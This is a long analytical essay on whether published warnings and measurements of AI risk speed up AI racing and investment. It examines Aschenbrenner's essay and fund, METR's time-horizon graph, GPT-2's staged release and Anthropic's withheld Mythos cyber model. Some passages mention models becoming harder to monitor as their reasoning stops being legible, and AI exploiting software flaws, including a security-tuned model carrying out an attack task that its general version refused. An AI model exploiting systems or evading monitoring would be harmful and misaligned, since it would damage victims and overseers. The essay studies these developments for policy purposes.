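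The essay's influence on officials is hard to establish, and there is no well-documented case of an official changing a decision because of it. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, credited Aschenbrenner with "outsize influence from Silicon Valley to D.C." Ivanka Trump recommended the essay on social media in September 2024, though she held no office at the time.

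The effect on investment is much easier to see, because Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund with the same name as his essay. According to kiankyars (2026), who examined its filings, the main fund took its first money on 1 November 2024 and had raised $1.76 billion from 93 investors by March 2026. Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. Many of the later investors were probably responding to the essay's success, but the first backers cannot have been, since Aschenbrenner's website already named them when the essay came out.

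The fund grew quickly on borrowed money and nearly collapsed. It managed more than $20 billion before July 2026. That month AI shares fell, banks demanded repayment, and Aschenbrenner had to sell most of the fund's public holdings to the investment firm Citadel at a discount. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026) reported in August that the American securities regulator had sent subpoenas to banks about the fund's trading. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) reports that, despite the 65% loss, the fund was still up 88.5% for the year to September. If both figures are right, the fund had multiplied its investors' money more than fivefold in the first six months.

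By November the fund managed more than $10 billion, including a stake in Anthropic worth an estimated $5 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026). About half of the fund was therefore invested in a company building the technology that the essay describes as the most dangerous in history. The essay's author profits if readers accept its argument, though someone who sincerely believed the argument might well make the same investments.

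Only part of the fund's money went into building AI. Buying existing shares on a stock exchange pays the previous owner and helps the company only indirectly, by making it easier to raise money later. Buying new shares in a private company pays for its computers and staff. But by 2026 Anthropic had so many willing investors that the fund's money probably replaced other investors' money more than it added to the total.

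### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It was the first item on the commission's list. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the American military. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had offered almost no evidence that China was in such a race.

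The proposal closely resembled the end of Aschenbrenner's essay, published five months earlier. But people had been comparing AI with the Manhattan Project for years, including Altman in his 2015 email to Musk, so the shared comparison is weak evidence that the commissioners took it from Aschenbrenner.

Later policy adopted the language of a race more readily than the commission's plan. In January 2025 President Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle as they announced Stargate, a private project to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. The administration's AI strategy that July was titled *Winning the Race*. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The mission gives scientists AI tools and government data, whereas the commission had asked for a programme to build AGI.

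Aschenbrenner had asked whether anyone would carry out the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates, implying that nobody should. The government did the opposite of what he wanted. Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that in November 2025 the administration authorised 70,000 advanced chips for companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The leading laboratories also remained in private hands. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and few investors would pay that for a company they expected the state to absorb.

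Officials may cite a document only to explain a decision they had already made. The American government adopted the idea of a race with China, which was common in Washington well before 2024, and ignored Aschenbrenner's more unusual advice. His essay therefore probably helped officials defend the policy more than it helped them decide on it. This can still do harm, because officials who have used fear of a rival to justify a programme will find it awkward to cut the programme when the rival turns out to be weaker.

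### When the rival really is ahead

Flerov's letter to Stalin also warned about a rival's lead, and he was right that the Americans were building a bomb. A Soviet leader who ignored every such letter would have been badly surprised. In 1934, the year of Steed's article, British newspapers claimed that the Nazis had built a secret air force larger than Britain's. They were wrong about its size, but the secret air force existed, and it bombed London six years later. A reader in 1934 could not easily have known that the story about aircraft deserved more attention than Steed's story about germs.

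Christian Ruhl, who wrote the Bulletin article with Belfield, argued in reply to the longer study that a government very uncertain about a rival should weigh the possible outcomes instead of simply being sceptical. In 1942, he said, one possible outcome was that Hitler would be the only man with an atomic bomb. Belfield agreed that the scientists had been right to start, given what they knew.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice depends on checking. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a rival is building a decisive weapon. The losses in the table are invented, on a scale where 100 is the loss if only the rival gets the weapon.

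| Response | Loss if the rival is building | Loss if it is not | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the warning | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Race at once | 40 | 20 | 26 |
| Check first, and race only if necessary | 45 | 0 | 13.5 |

Racing at once is slightly better than ignoring the warning, as Ruhl's argument would suggest. But if racing has a 50% chance of provoking an idle rival into starting, the average loss when the rival is idle rises from 20 to 30. The overall average rises to 33, which is worse than doing nothing. Checking first is best by a wide margin, even though the delay makes a real race a little harder to win. Even if the check missed half of all real programmes, the average loss would be about 22, still lower than from racing at once. Checking would lose this advantage if it took so long that the rival finished first, as people who expect very fast progress in AI fear.

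### Writing about a race

Anyone warning about a rival should first separate what it can do, what it intends to do and what it is doing. Schmidt assumed that China would meet a target it had set, and American analysts in the 1950s assumed that Soviet factories able to make missiles were making them. For AI, Belfield suggests looking at where computing power is and who uses it, what governments spend, and whether leading researchers stop publishing. Whoever gives the warning should say which of these signs are present and which are missing. A Chinese company's ambition to build AGI, for instance, does not show that the Chinese state has a crash programme.

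Public demonstrations need particular care. The engineer Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin article, argues that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily and so lead others to spend heavily on something that may be unachievable. Khrushchev did something similar with missiles. Secret evidence is also hard to challenge. Ellsberg blamed much of his own error on his security clearances, because access to secret estimates made him trust them. If the author cannot publish the evidence, somebody with the same access and no stake in the programme should try to refute it.

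A warning about a rival's lead should include a probability, the evidence that would change it, and a date for reviewing it. If the Manhattan Project's scientists had agreed in 1942 to review the German threat every six months, others might have left the project when Rotblat did.

A government told only that it is behind will naturally try to get ahead, so the warning should discuss other responses in equal detail. The Allies sabotaged heavy water production in Norway, which hindered the German reactor project without bringing an American bomb any closer. With AI, a government can protect companies from theft, pay for better intelligence, limit chip exports, or negotiate rules that each side can verify. An author who stands to gain from one of these responses, or from racing, should disclose that at the beginning.

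The clearest sign that the warning has backfired is that a rival's planners quote it to justify a new programme. Another is that a government learns the rival was not racing but continues its own programme anyway. In either case, the author should publish a correction as prominently as the warning, because officials still took Steed's documents seriously ten years after he wrote about them.

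## Publishing measurements of dangerous AI abilities

Measuring what AI systems can do makes a government less likely to race an imaginary rival. The best-known such measurement is METR's graph of time horizons, the lengths of the tasks that models can complete. METR made it because AI that can do AI research might improve itself faster than anyone could make it safe. Investors have since used the graph as a reason to invest more in AI.

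### How METR computes a time horizon

METR mostly uses tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. Rein, who co-wrote the original study, gives examples in the AXRP podcast interview *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Picking out the file most likely to contain a password takes a person a few seconds. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes an expert a few minutes. Repairing a neural network that somebody has deliberately scrambled takes about eight hours.

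METR pays skilled contractors to attempt most of the tasks. It averages only the successful times, using the geometric mean so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. If three people take 20, 40 and 80 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of 20 × 40 × 80, or 40 minutes, whereas the ordinary average is about 47.

The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line relating the model's chance of success to how long the task takes a human (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The following example uses an invented model and five tasks.

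| Human time | Successes in six runs | Chance on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 | 82% |
| 30 minutes | 4 | 68% |
| 1 hour | 3 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 2 | 32% |
| 4 hours | 1 | 18% |

This model has a time horizon of one hour at a 50% success rate, but only about 17 minutes at 80%.

The hour in a one-hour horizon is how long the task takes a person, not how long the model can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster when they succeed. The chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, rather than being even for each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

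### From two seconds to a working week

METR published its first results in March 2025, covering twelve models. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* reports task lengths ranging from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). That is a 1,500-fold increase in six years, or a doubling about every seven months.

In early 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. Using the revised figures, the essay *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons had recently been doubling about every 3.5 months. At that rate horizons grow about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold at the original rate.

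By then, the newest models were too capable for METR to measure well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. In May, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

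METR responded with a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main figures as reported by The Information. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates because paying experts to spend weeks on a test is expensive.

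The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But an error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. Even a steady doubling time can be misleading. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

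Models also do worse at work that a computer cannot grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests and that its staff judged none of them useful. Even so, the best models had improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

OpenAI and Google have begun to report time horizons for the work their own employees give to AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these with horizons extrapolated from METR's graph at an 80% success rate, which are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Faisal, the companies' figures are about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. An investor who reads METR's graph as a forecast of office work could therefore pay far too much.

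### What investors did with the graph

*2026: This is AGI*, a January 2026 essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, calls the performance of long-horizon agents the "one exponential curve to bet on". It cites METR's finding that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months, and projects from this trend that agents will reliably do a day's work by 2028, a year's by 2034 and a century's by 2037. It tells founders that "the ambitious version of your roadmap just became the realistic one."

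The copied growth rate shows that Sequoia took its forecast from METR's graph, but it is much less clear that the graph changed what the firm funded. Sequoia had invested in OpenAI in 2021, four years before METR published anything on time horizons. Its essay mentions coding agents such as Claude Code first, as products that had just become good enough to count as AGI, and thanks employees of OpenAI and Anthropic for reading drafts. With such contacts, Sequoia had other ways to learn that AI was improving. It probably used the graph more to persuade founders and other investors than to decide what to fund.

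A second firm used METR's figures less carefully. Foundation Capital's *Software, meet your new user* claims that "the longest task an AI agent can complete autonomously" grew from 2 hours to 12 in a year. Those figures were the task lengths at which the best models were expected to succeed half the time, and the article omits the wide margin of error on the 12-hour figure. It uses the figures to introduce a discussion from the firm's annual investor meeting, so METR's warning about AI research had become part of how the firm explained its market to its investors.

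Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up progress, as quoted by Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. American law requires companies to disclose serious risks to people buying their shares, so the statement isn't good evidence of a sales pitch. A buyer could still take it as a reason to invest.

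### The comparison with Moore's law

In 1965 the chip maker Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular rate. The prediction, later called Moore's law, came true partly because the industry believed it. Moore said in 2000 that it had become "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy". Each company expected its rivals to match the predicted rate, so each invested enough to match it too.

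In 2026 a critic who had written one of METR's test tasks argued that the time horizon graph works in the same way. On this view, if enough investors expect horizons to keep doubling, they will pay for the computers that make it happen, even if AI companies don't train on METR's tasks or care about its scores. The critic also thought companies, investors and suppliers could act on the graph more easily than the public, though governments might learn something useful from it.

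Companies could coordinate around Moore's law more easily than they can around a time horizon. A chip maker could not produce smaller components until its suppliers had built the machines for them, so companies used a shared timetable to plan what to have ready and when. A forecast that AI will be able to complete 16-hour tasks doesn't show an AI company what to build. A METR researcher, responding to a similar worry in a personal capacity, said that companies would find it much harder to plan around a time horizon than around the next generation of chips.

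Companies don't seem to have treated the published rate as a shared target either. METR's headline estimate was that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, and companies have since progressed about twice as fast. But METR also said in the same 2025 report that progress might recently have sped up, so an investor could have taken the faster rate from there.

### Whether progress sped up after March 2025

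Some of the critic's readers replied that the trend was older than the graph. Every model in the original study was already out when METR published the graph, so the graph cannot have influenced any of them. If it later sped up progress, the doubling time should have fallen after March 2025, but estimates differ on whether it did.

| Estimate | Models from 2024 | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| METR's first draft, December 2024 | 4 months | |
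| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 185 days | 135 days for 2025 |
| METR's 2026 revision | 4 months for 2024 and 2025 together | 3 months for 2025 alone |
| METR's latest update, November 2026 | | 3.6 months |

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimates that progress sped up by more than a third in 2025. But Rein recalls in the AXRP interview that METR's first version of its time-horizon graph, from December 2024, already showed the time horizons of 2024 models doubling every four months, about the latest rate. Rein added that fitting separate lines to ten or fifteen points is "pretty sketchy".

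Other evidence also suggests that the change came before publication. *METR Time Horizons* notes that a separate index of AI ability, from the research group Epoch AI, began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. The essay attributes this to companies making much more use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. They would have had good reason to do that without METR.

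Another reply was that progress follows scaling laws regardless of how people react to a graph. These laws relate a model's ability to the computing power and data used to train it. This reply is incomplete, because someone still has to decide to buy the computers. Rein came to see the trend as close to an economic model, driven by firms competing to train better systems. Expectations that attract investment could speed up that process.

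But the graph would have to attract an enormous amount of money to make much difference. The computing power used for training has grown about three- to fourfold a year. If investors had paid for 1% more of it because of the graph, and if computing power were all that limited progress, AI would be about three days ahead of where it would otherwise be. With 10% more, it would be about four weeks ahead. These percentages are hypothetical, and nobody has shown that the graph led to any extra computing power.

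### Testing the defence

The METR researcher thought the graph had done much more good than harm. AI companies already believed that AI might soon improve itself and were openly trying to make that happen, but the public didn't know it might be only a few years away. Publishing the graph would therefore change the public's beliefs more than the companies'.

The researcher also described what we would expect to see if the graph's main effect had been to spur investment in self-improving AI. Companies would be asking METR how to make their models better at working alone. Business customers would choose models by time horizon. Public or leaked roadmaps would include targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter.

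No such roadmap was public by December 2026. OpenAI's best-known target, set in October 2025, was to have an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, considered Astra to be that intern. When he presented the goal, he also described progress by how long tasks take people, so OpenAI was thinking in METR's unit even though it didn't set a target in hours. OpenAI and Google now report time horizons for internal work, which is further evidence that the unit has spread. Both companies use it to describe what their models do, but a manager could easily turn such a description into next year's goal.

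There is no sign that customers choose models by time horizon. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, leads with scores in mathematics, reasoning puzzles and hacking. It also quotes the makers of the coding agent Devin, who praise the model's results on their own internal benchmark. A business that can test a model on its own work doesn't need METR's average over other people's tasks. Only METR and the companies could say whether companies have asked METR for advice on building agents, and none of them has reported such requests.

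An AI company employee who joined the discussion thought outsiders exaggerate how much the leading companies care about benchmarks in general, and said ordinary users neither know nor care about the scores when they choose a model. According to the employee, the company openly cared about long tasks and AI research, but METR's benchmark had not influenced this. The employee had an interest in saying that the company sets its own priorities, and could not speak for its funders. Still, the account fits the launch announcement and the roadmap.

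The predictions are a weak test, however, because the researcher described what would follow if investment were the graph's primary effect, and a smaller effect would leave less evidence. They also cover companies and their customers, while the best evidence of influence concerns venture capital. The record to December 2026 makes it unlikely that AI companies are guided by METR's graph, but it doesn't rule out that the graph made it somewhat easier for start-ups to raise money.

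### The case for telling everyone

Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation where METR began as a team, defended this kind of publication before the graph existed. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he accepted that publishing evaluations might increase investment in AI, but argued that publishing them would reduce the danger overall.

1. Developers and regulators who underestimate AI take too few precautions. Accurate information gives them time to prepare.
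2. Progress that comes early is partly borrowed from later. If companies make the easy improvements to AI agents now, fewer will be left to arrive all at once when the underlying models are more dangerous.
3. Agents built on language models work in small steps that people can read. If publication steers developers toward such agents, it steers them toward a relatively safe design.

The first reason has held up best, because even specialists underestimate AI. In January 2026 Cotra expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she considered her forecasts much too conservative, and Astra passed 24 hours by September. People who follow AI less closely probably underestimate it more. But knowing about a danger only helps those who can do something about it, and neither the critic nor the METR researcher named a decision that the graph had changed.

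The third reason has weakened. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told 80,000 Hours that readable reasoning is a "very nice safety property" but might not last. Training that rewards only the right answer does nothing to keep a model's reasoning in plain English.

Barnes also wanted outsiders to measure models because a company can build a dangerous system and use it internally for months before customers see it. She did not want the gap between what companies have and what outsiders have properly examined to become "arbitrarily large". A company can announce its own progress, as OpenAI does, but readers have good reason to suspect advertising. METR doesn't sell models, so its figures are more credible and therefore more useful to investors as well as to the public.

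### What METR did to limit the hype

According to the researcher, METR publishes no leaderboard and did not colour the points on its original graph by company, so that readers would see a trend rather than a contest. METR also keeps many of its tasks private, mainly so that models cannot learn the answers in training. Its paper discusses risks in several places, and it has published caveats and follow-up studies.

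These choices probably help only a little. METR still names each model and releases its raw data, so anyone can rank them in a few minutes. A company that cannot get the private tasks can write similar ones. Foundation Capital's sentence about the "longest task" shows how easily people drop a caveat when they repeat a number.

The researcher had also considered publishing less often, making a worse benchmark or seeking less publicity, but found none of these appealing at the time. Making a benchmark worse on purpose would be a poor choice because investors would still have the companies' own claims, but regulators would lose the best independent check on those claims.

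METR faced a harder version of this problem in November 2026, when it examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the result as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

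Anthropic may well have been right that rivals would copy what they read, but it also had a commercial reason to keep such information secret. The redactions protect against imitation by other laboratories, but they don't reduce the effect on investors and governments, who care most about the headline figure, and they make that figure harder to check. METR limited the damage by reserving the right to say that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. METR could go further by letting independent experts see the full evidence in confidence, as biologists now do with sensitive data on DNA screening.

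### Choosing what to measure

An evaluator should first name a decision that the measurement could change and who would make it. If nobody outside the industry would act differently after seeing the result, developers and investors are likely to be its main users. The critic suggested putting more work into measurements that imply how developers ought to behave. For example, if a test measures how well people can monitor a model, a company that wants a better score has a reason to make its model easier to supervise.

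Evaluators still need to measure general ability, because a regulator cannot judge whether precautions are adequate without knowing what abilities they must contain. Evaluators can print the margin of error and the 80% horizon as prominently as the 50% horizon, and put results on messy, open-ended work in the same graph. This would inform the public better and give investors less reason to expect a machine capable of a century of work by 2037. When a fund misquotes the figure, the evaluator can publish a prompt correction with little effort.

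METR should worry if a company sets its staff a time-horizon target, or if fundraising documents start to cite the graph to justify the size of a deal. It could look for both by asking companies and investors each year how they use its figures and publishing the answers. Signs of excessive caution would be outside estimates that fall months behind what companies know about their own models, or officials surprised by an ability that evaluators had already measured.

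## Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release

Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment because rivals might have learned from it. A company can instead announce what a new model can do but refuse to release it. Rivals then have evidence that the ability exists but not the means to copy it. Smyth thought the bombing of Hiroshima had revealed the same kind of fact. But the company also sells AI, so rivals have to decide how much of the announcement to believe.

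### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote realistic paragraphs, and released only a small version. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reports that the company at first withheld the code and training data because of fears about fake news. OpenAI staged the rest of the release, publishing larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. The company's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the gaps between releases gave it time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

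By August, six months after the announcement, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model five times as large. But nobody had yet released a model of GPT-2's full size, and two other teams had publicly adopted staged release for their own models. The announcement therefore seems to have spread some caution as well as interest.

Research during those months found little harm. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda, but in November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey, people rated the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version already public, so withholding the last version did little to protect readers. OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat, but anyone could already misuse the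 smaller versions, so the lack of known misuse suggests that the original fear was exaggerated, not that the delay worked.

### What Anthropic said about Mythos

Seven years later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years.

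Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could repair such flaws, through Project Glasswing. It named eleven partners, including Google, Microsoft, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase, the security firm CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits buy Anthropic's own product, so they probably cost the company less than their face value. Participants pay for the model once the credits run out.

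Anthropic described some flaws that makers had already patched. For many others it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that hides the details but can later prove that the company knew them. Breit offered physicists much the same protection in 1940, when he promised to print their withheld papers with the original dates.

Anthropic was less careful to avoid presenting AI as a race between countries. It called the new abilities another reason why America and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". A reader in Beijing could learn from one page that the abilities existed, that an American company had them, and that the company wanted America to stay ahead. On the same page, Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread, which a rival could read as encouragement.

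### How far ahead Mythos was

If Mythos was only slightly ahead of other models, the announcement could not have sped rivals up by much. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them measuring how well a model turns a known flaw into a working exploit. It put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in late April, about three months ahead. The British government's AI Security Institute also found an advance, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

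It is less clear that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations and found that the total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

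The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, got eight much smaller models to detect a flaw that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. The article concludes that Mythos was real but also "in part, theatre". Fort's test does not prove that small models could have replaced Mythos, because a flaw is easier to recognise once somebody has announced it.

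A developer exactly on Epoch AI's trend would have matched Mythos by about November 2026 without any announcement. According to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*, Amodei expected open-source and Chinese developers to need 6 to 12 months. If these estimates are right, the announcement could have saved most serious rivals at most some months of work.

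### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded within a week. On 14 April, its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI planned to widen access to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, and said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". That reads like a criticism of Glasswing, and it was also a pitch to the security teams Anthropic had left out. On 7 May, OpenAI announced a stronger version in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

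OpenAI had paid for defensive research since 2023 and had opened its access programme in February, so it would almost certainly have sold a model for security work even without Mythos. Mythos may have affected the date of the April announcement and the size of the programme.

### 360 and the Chinese reaction

The response closest to a steering effect came from 360, a large Chinese security company. In June its founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented one AI tool for finding software flaws and another for defence. The Decoder quotes him as saying, "We cannot afford to wait." Quartz (2026) reports that he called Mythos-like systems a powerful weapon that "cannot be held only by others". Zhou also warned of "one-way transparency", in which Americans could probe Chinese systems and China could not respond.

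But 360 was working on such tools before Anthropic's announcement. Insurance Journal (2026) describes a 22 April report by Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, on the company's recent claims. Earlier in the year, 360 had said its AI tools sped up the discovery of flaws, and by April it claimed nearly 1,000 discoveries. Benincasa did not think the system matched Mythos. According to SecurityWeek, he considered it closer to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the work.

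Zhou's claims also resemble a sales pitch. By June the company claimed to have found 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or about 3%. Reuters could not verify the figures. Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with one flaw that 360 said it had found. Zhou admitted that Chinese models were 20% to 30% behind American ones, but argued that his company's tools and data made up the difference. He could use Anthropic's publicity to sell his product by comparing it to Mythos.

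Defence and attack are hard to separate here. Chinese law requires researchers to report flaws to the government, which can use them for spying before anyone fixes them. A Chinese bank that buys the tool to protect itself may therefore also give the state ways to break into other people's systems.

Chinese commentators mostly believed Anthropic's announcement, and ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates several of their reactions. The technology outlet GeekPark defended the decision, arguing that publicity was needed to make defenders act. Its sister publication, Founder Park, compared Glasswing to a protection racket in which companies would pay Anthropic to keep them safe. Another writer said that Anthropic would not let people use its strongest model but was "telling you exactly how strong that model is".

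The consulting firm IDC's analysts in China worried more about exclusion. They wrote that Chinese companies had no place in Glasswing and could "only rely on their own efforts to develop the relevant technology". Anthropic's list of partners therefore gave Chinese companies a motive to develop the technology that the model's abilities alone would not have given them. The analysts overstated the problem in one respect, because repairs to open-source software are public and also protect Chinese users who install them.

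### Governments that wanted access

Several governments wanted to use the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, was already using Mythos. Britain had access through its AI Security Institute. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) describes European officials preparing to ask for access on 28 May. Four days later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency would get it. The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model* reports that Anthropic refused a request from a Chinese think tank.

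The European request was for protection, so it doesn't count as a steering effect. Most organisations with Mythos were scanning their own systems, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* cites a Financial Times report that the NSA was using the model offensively. About six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to adapt it. This is the best evidence of offensive use, but the public announcement probably had little to do with the NSA's work, since Anthropic had briefed federal officials beforehand.

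The Pentagon also had older reasons to spend. On 21 April, Sutton (2026) told a congressional committee on the Pentagon's behalf that the military had to "adopt and integrate frontier AI at speed". The testimony cited industry reports on how China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using AI, including one Google published in February. Those reports are risk writing too, and an official was using them to argue for more AI in the armed forces. But according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), the military's Cyber Command already had dedicated AI money for 2026, after years of preparation, and was using AI for both attack and defence.

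In June the American government restricted the technology instead. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that a directive of 12 June barred foreigners from two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic then suspended both for everyone, and the EU lost access within days of gaining it. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 under government pressure. Zhou gave his speech in June too, when the ban was a recent example of American control.

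On 22 June the cybersecurity agencies of America, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published a joint warning. The warning, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), predicts that AI will transform attack and defence within months. It names no company or model, and its advice is defensive: disconnect what doesn't need to be online, install patches faster, replace old systems and rehearse for a breach. A rival would find little in it to copy, but would also have no way to check the prediction.

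### Booz Allen's index

In September the consultancy Booz Allen, which works for the American military, ranked 18 American and Chinese models by their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Its index is the average of two scores, one for finding flaws and one for how far a model gets into a test network. Mythos scored 74 and 86, for an index of 80. The next model, Grok-4.5, had an index of 49, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, had 38. Booz Allen nevertheless expects that within six months most models will be able to carry out a whole attack (*The Offensive Frontier*, 2026).

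The company concludes from this that the United States should develop AI for attack and defence at the same time, because "defense without offensive innovation cedes initiative". But its three recommendations are mostly defensive. It wants defenders to use AI against automated attackers, the government to set deadlines for protecting critical services, and a national programme to test models and give defenders controlled access to them. The argument for developing AI for attack rests on an assertion about initiative, and none of the tests measured whether having that ability would make American networks safer.

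Booz Allen (2026) chose the tests, ran them and announced the index together with a new product for countering AI attackers, so the company profits when clients fear these models. That doesn't make the scores wrong, and Epoch AI also found that Mythos was well ahead.

Booz Allen found that a weaker Claude model rivalled Mythos when testers gave it better supporting software, so withholding the strongest model may gain less time than Epoch AI's figure of seven months suggests. It also found that an OpenAI model tuned for security work carried out an attack task that the general version had refused. Whether such a model serves defence therefore depends heavily on how well the company vets its customers.

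### Applying the five tests

| Test | OpenAI's cyber models | 360's tools | NSA's use of Mythos | Booz Allen's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private record | None public | None public, only a sales speech | None public, only unnamed sources | None public |
| Close timing | Yes, one week | Partly: a June launch, but earlier claims | Yes, twelve days, but after a private briefing | Partly: five months |
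| Weaker rival causes | No, a programme since February | No, earlier tools and an American ban | No, officials already knew | No, real AI-run attacks came first |
| Plan matches document | Partly: vetted access, which OpenAI already offered | Partly: the same aim, a different design | Yes, the same model | Yes, Mythos first and a call for an American lead |
| Working capability | Yes | Partly, most claims unconfirmed | Reportedly | None, it is a measurement |

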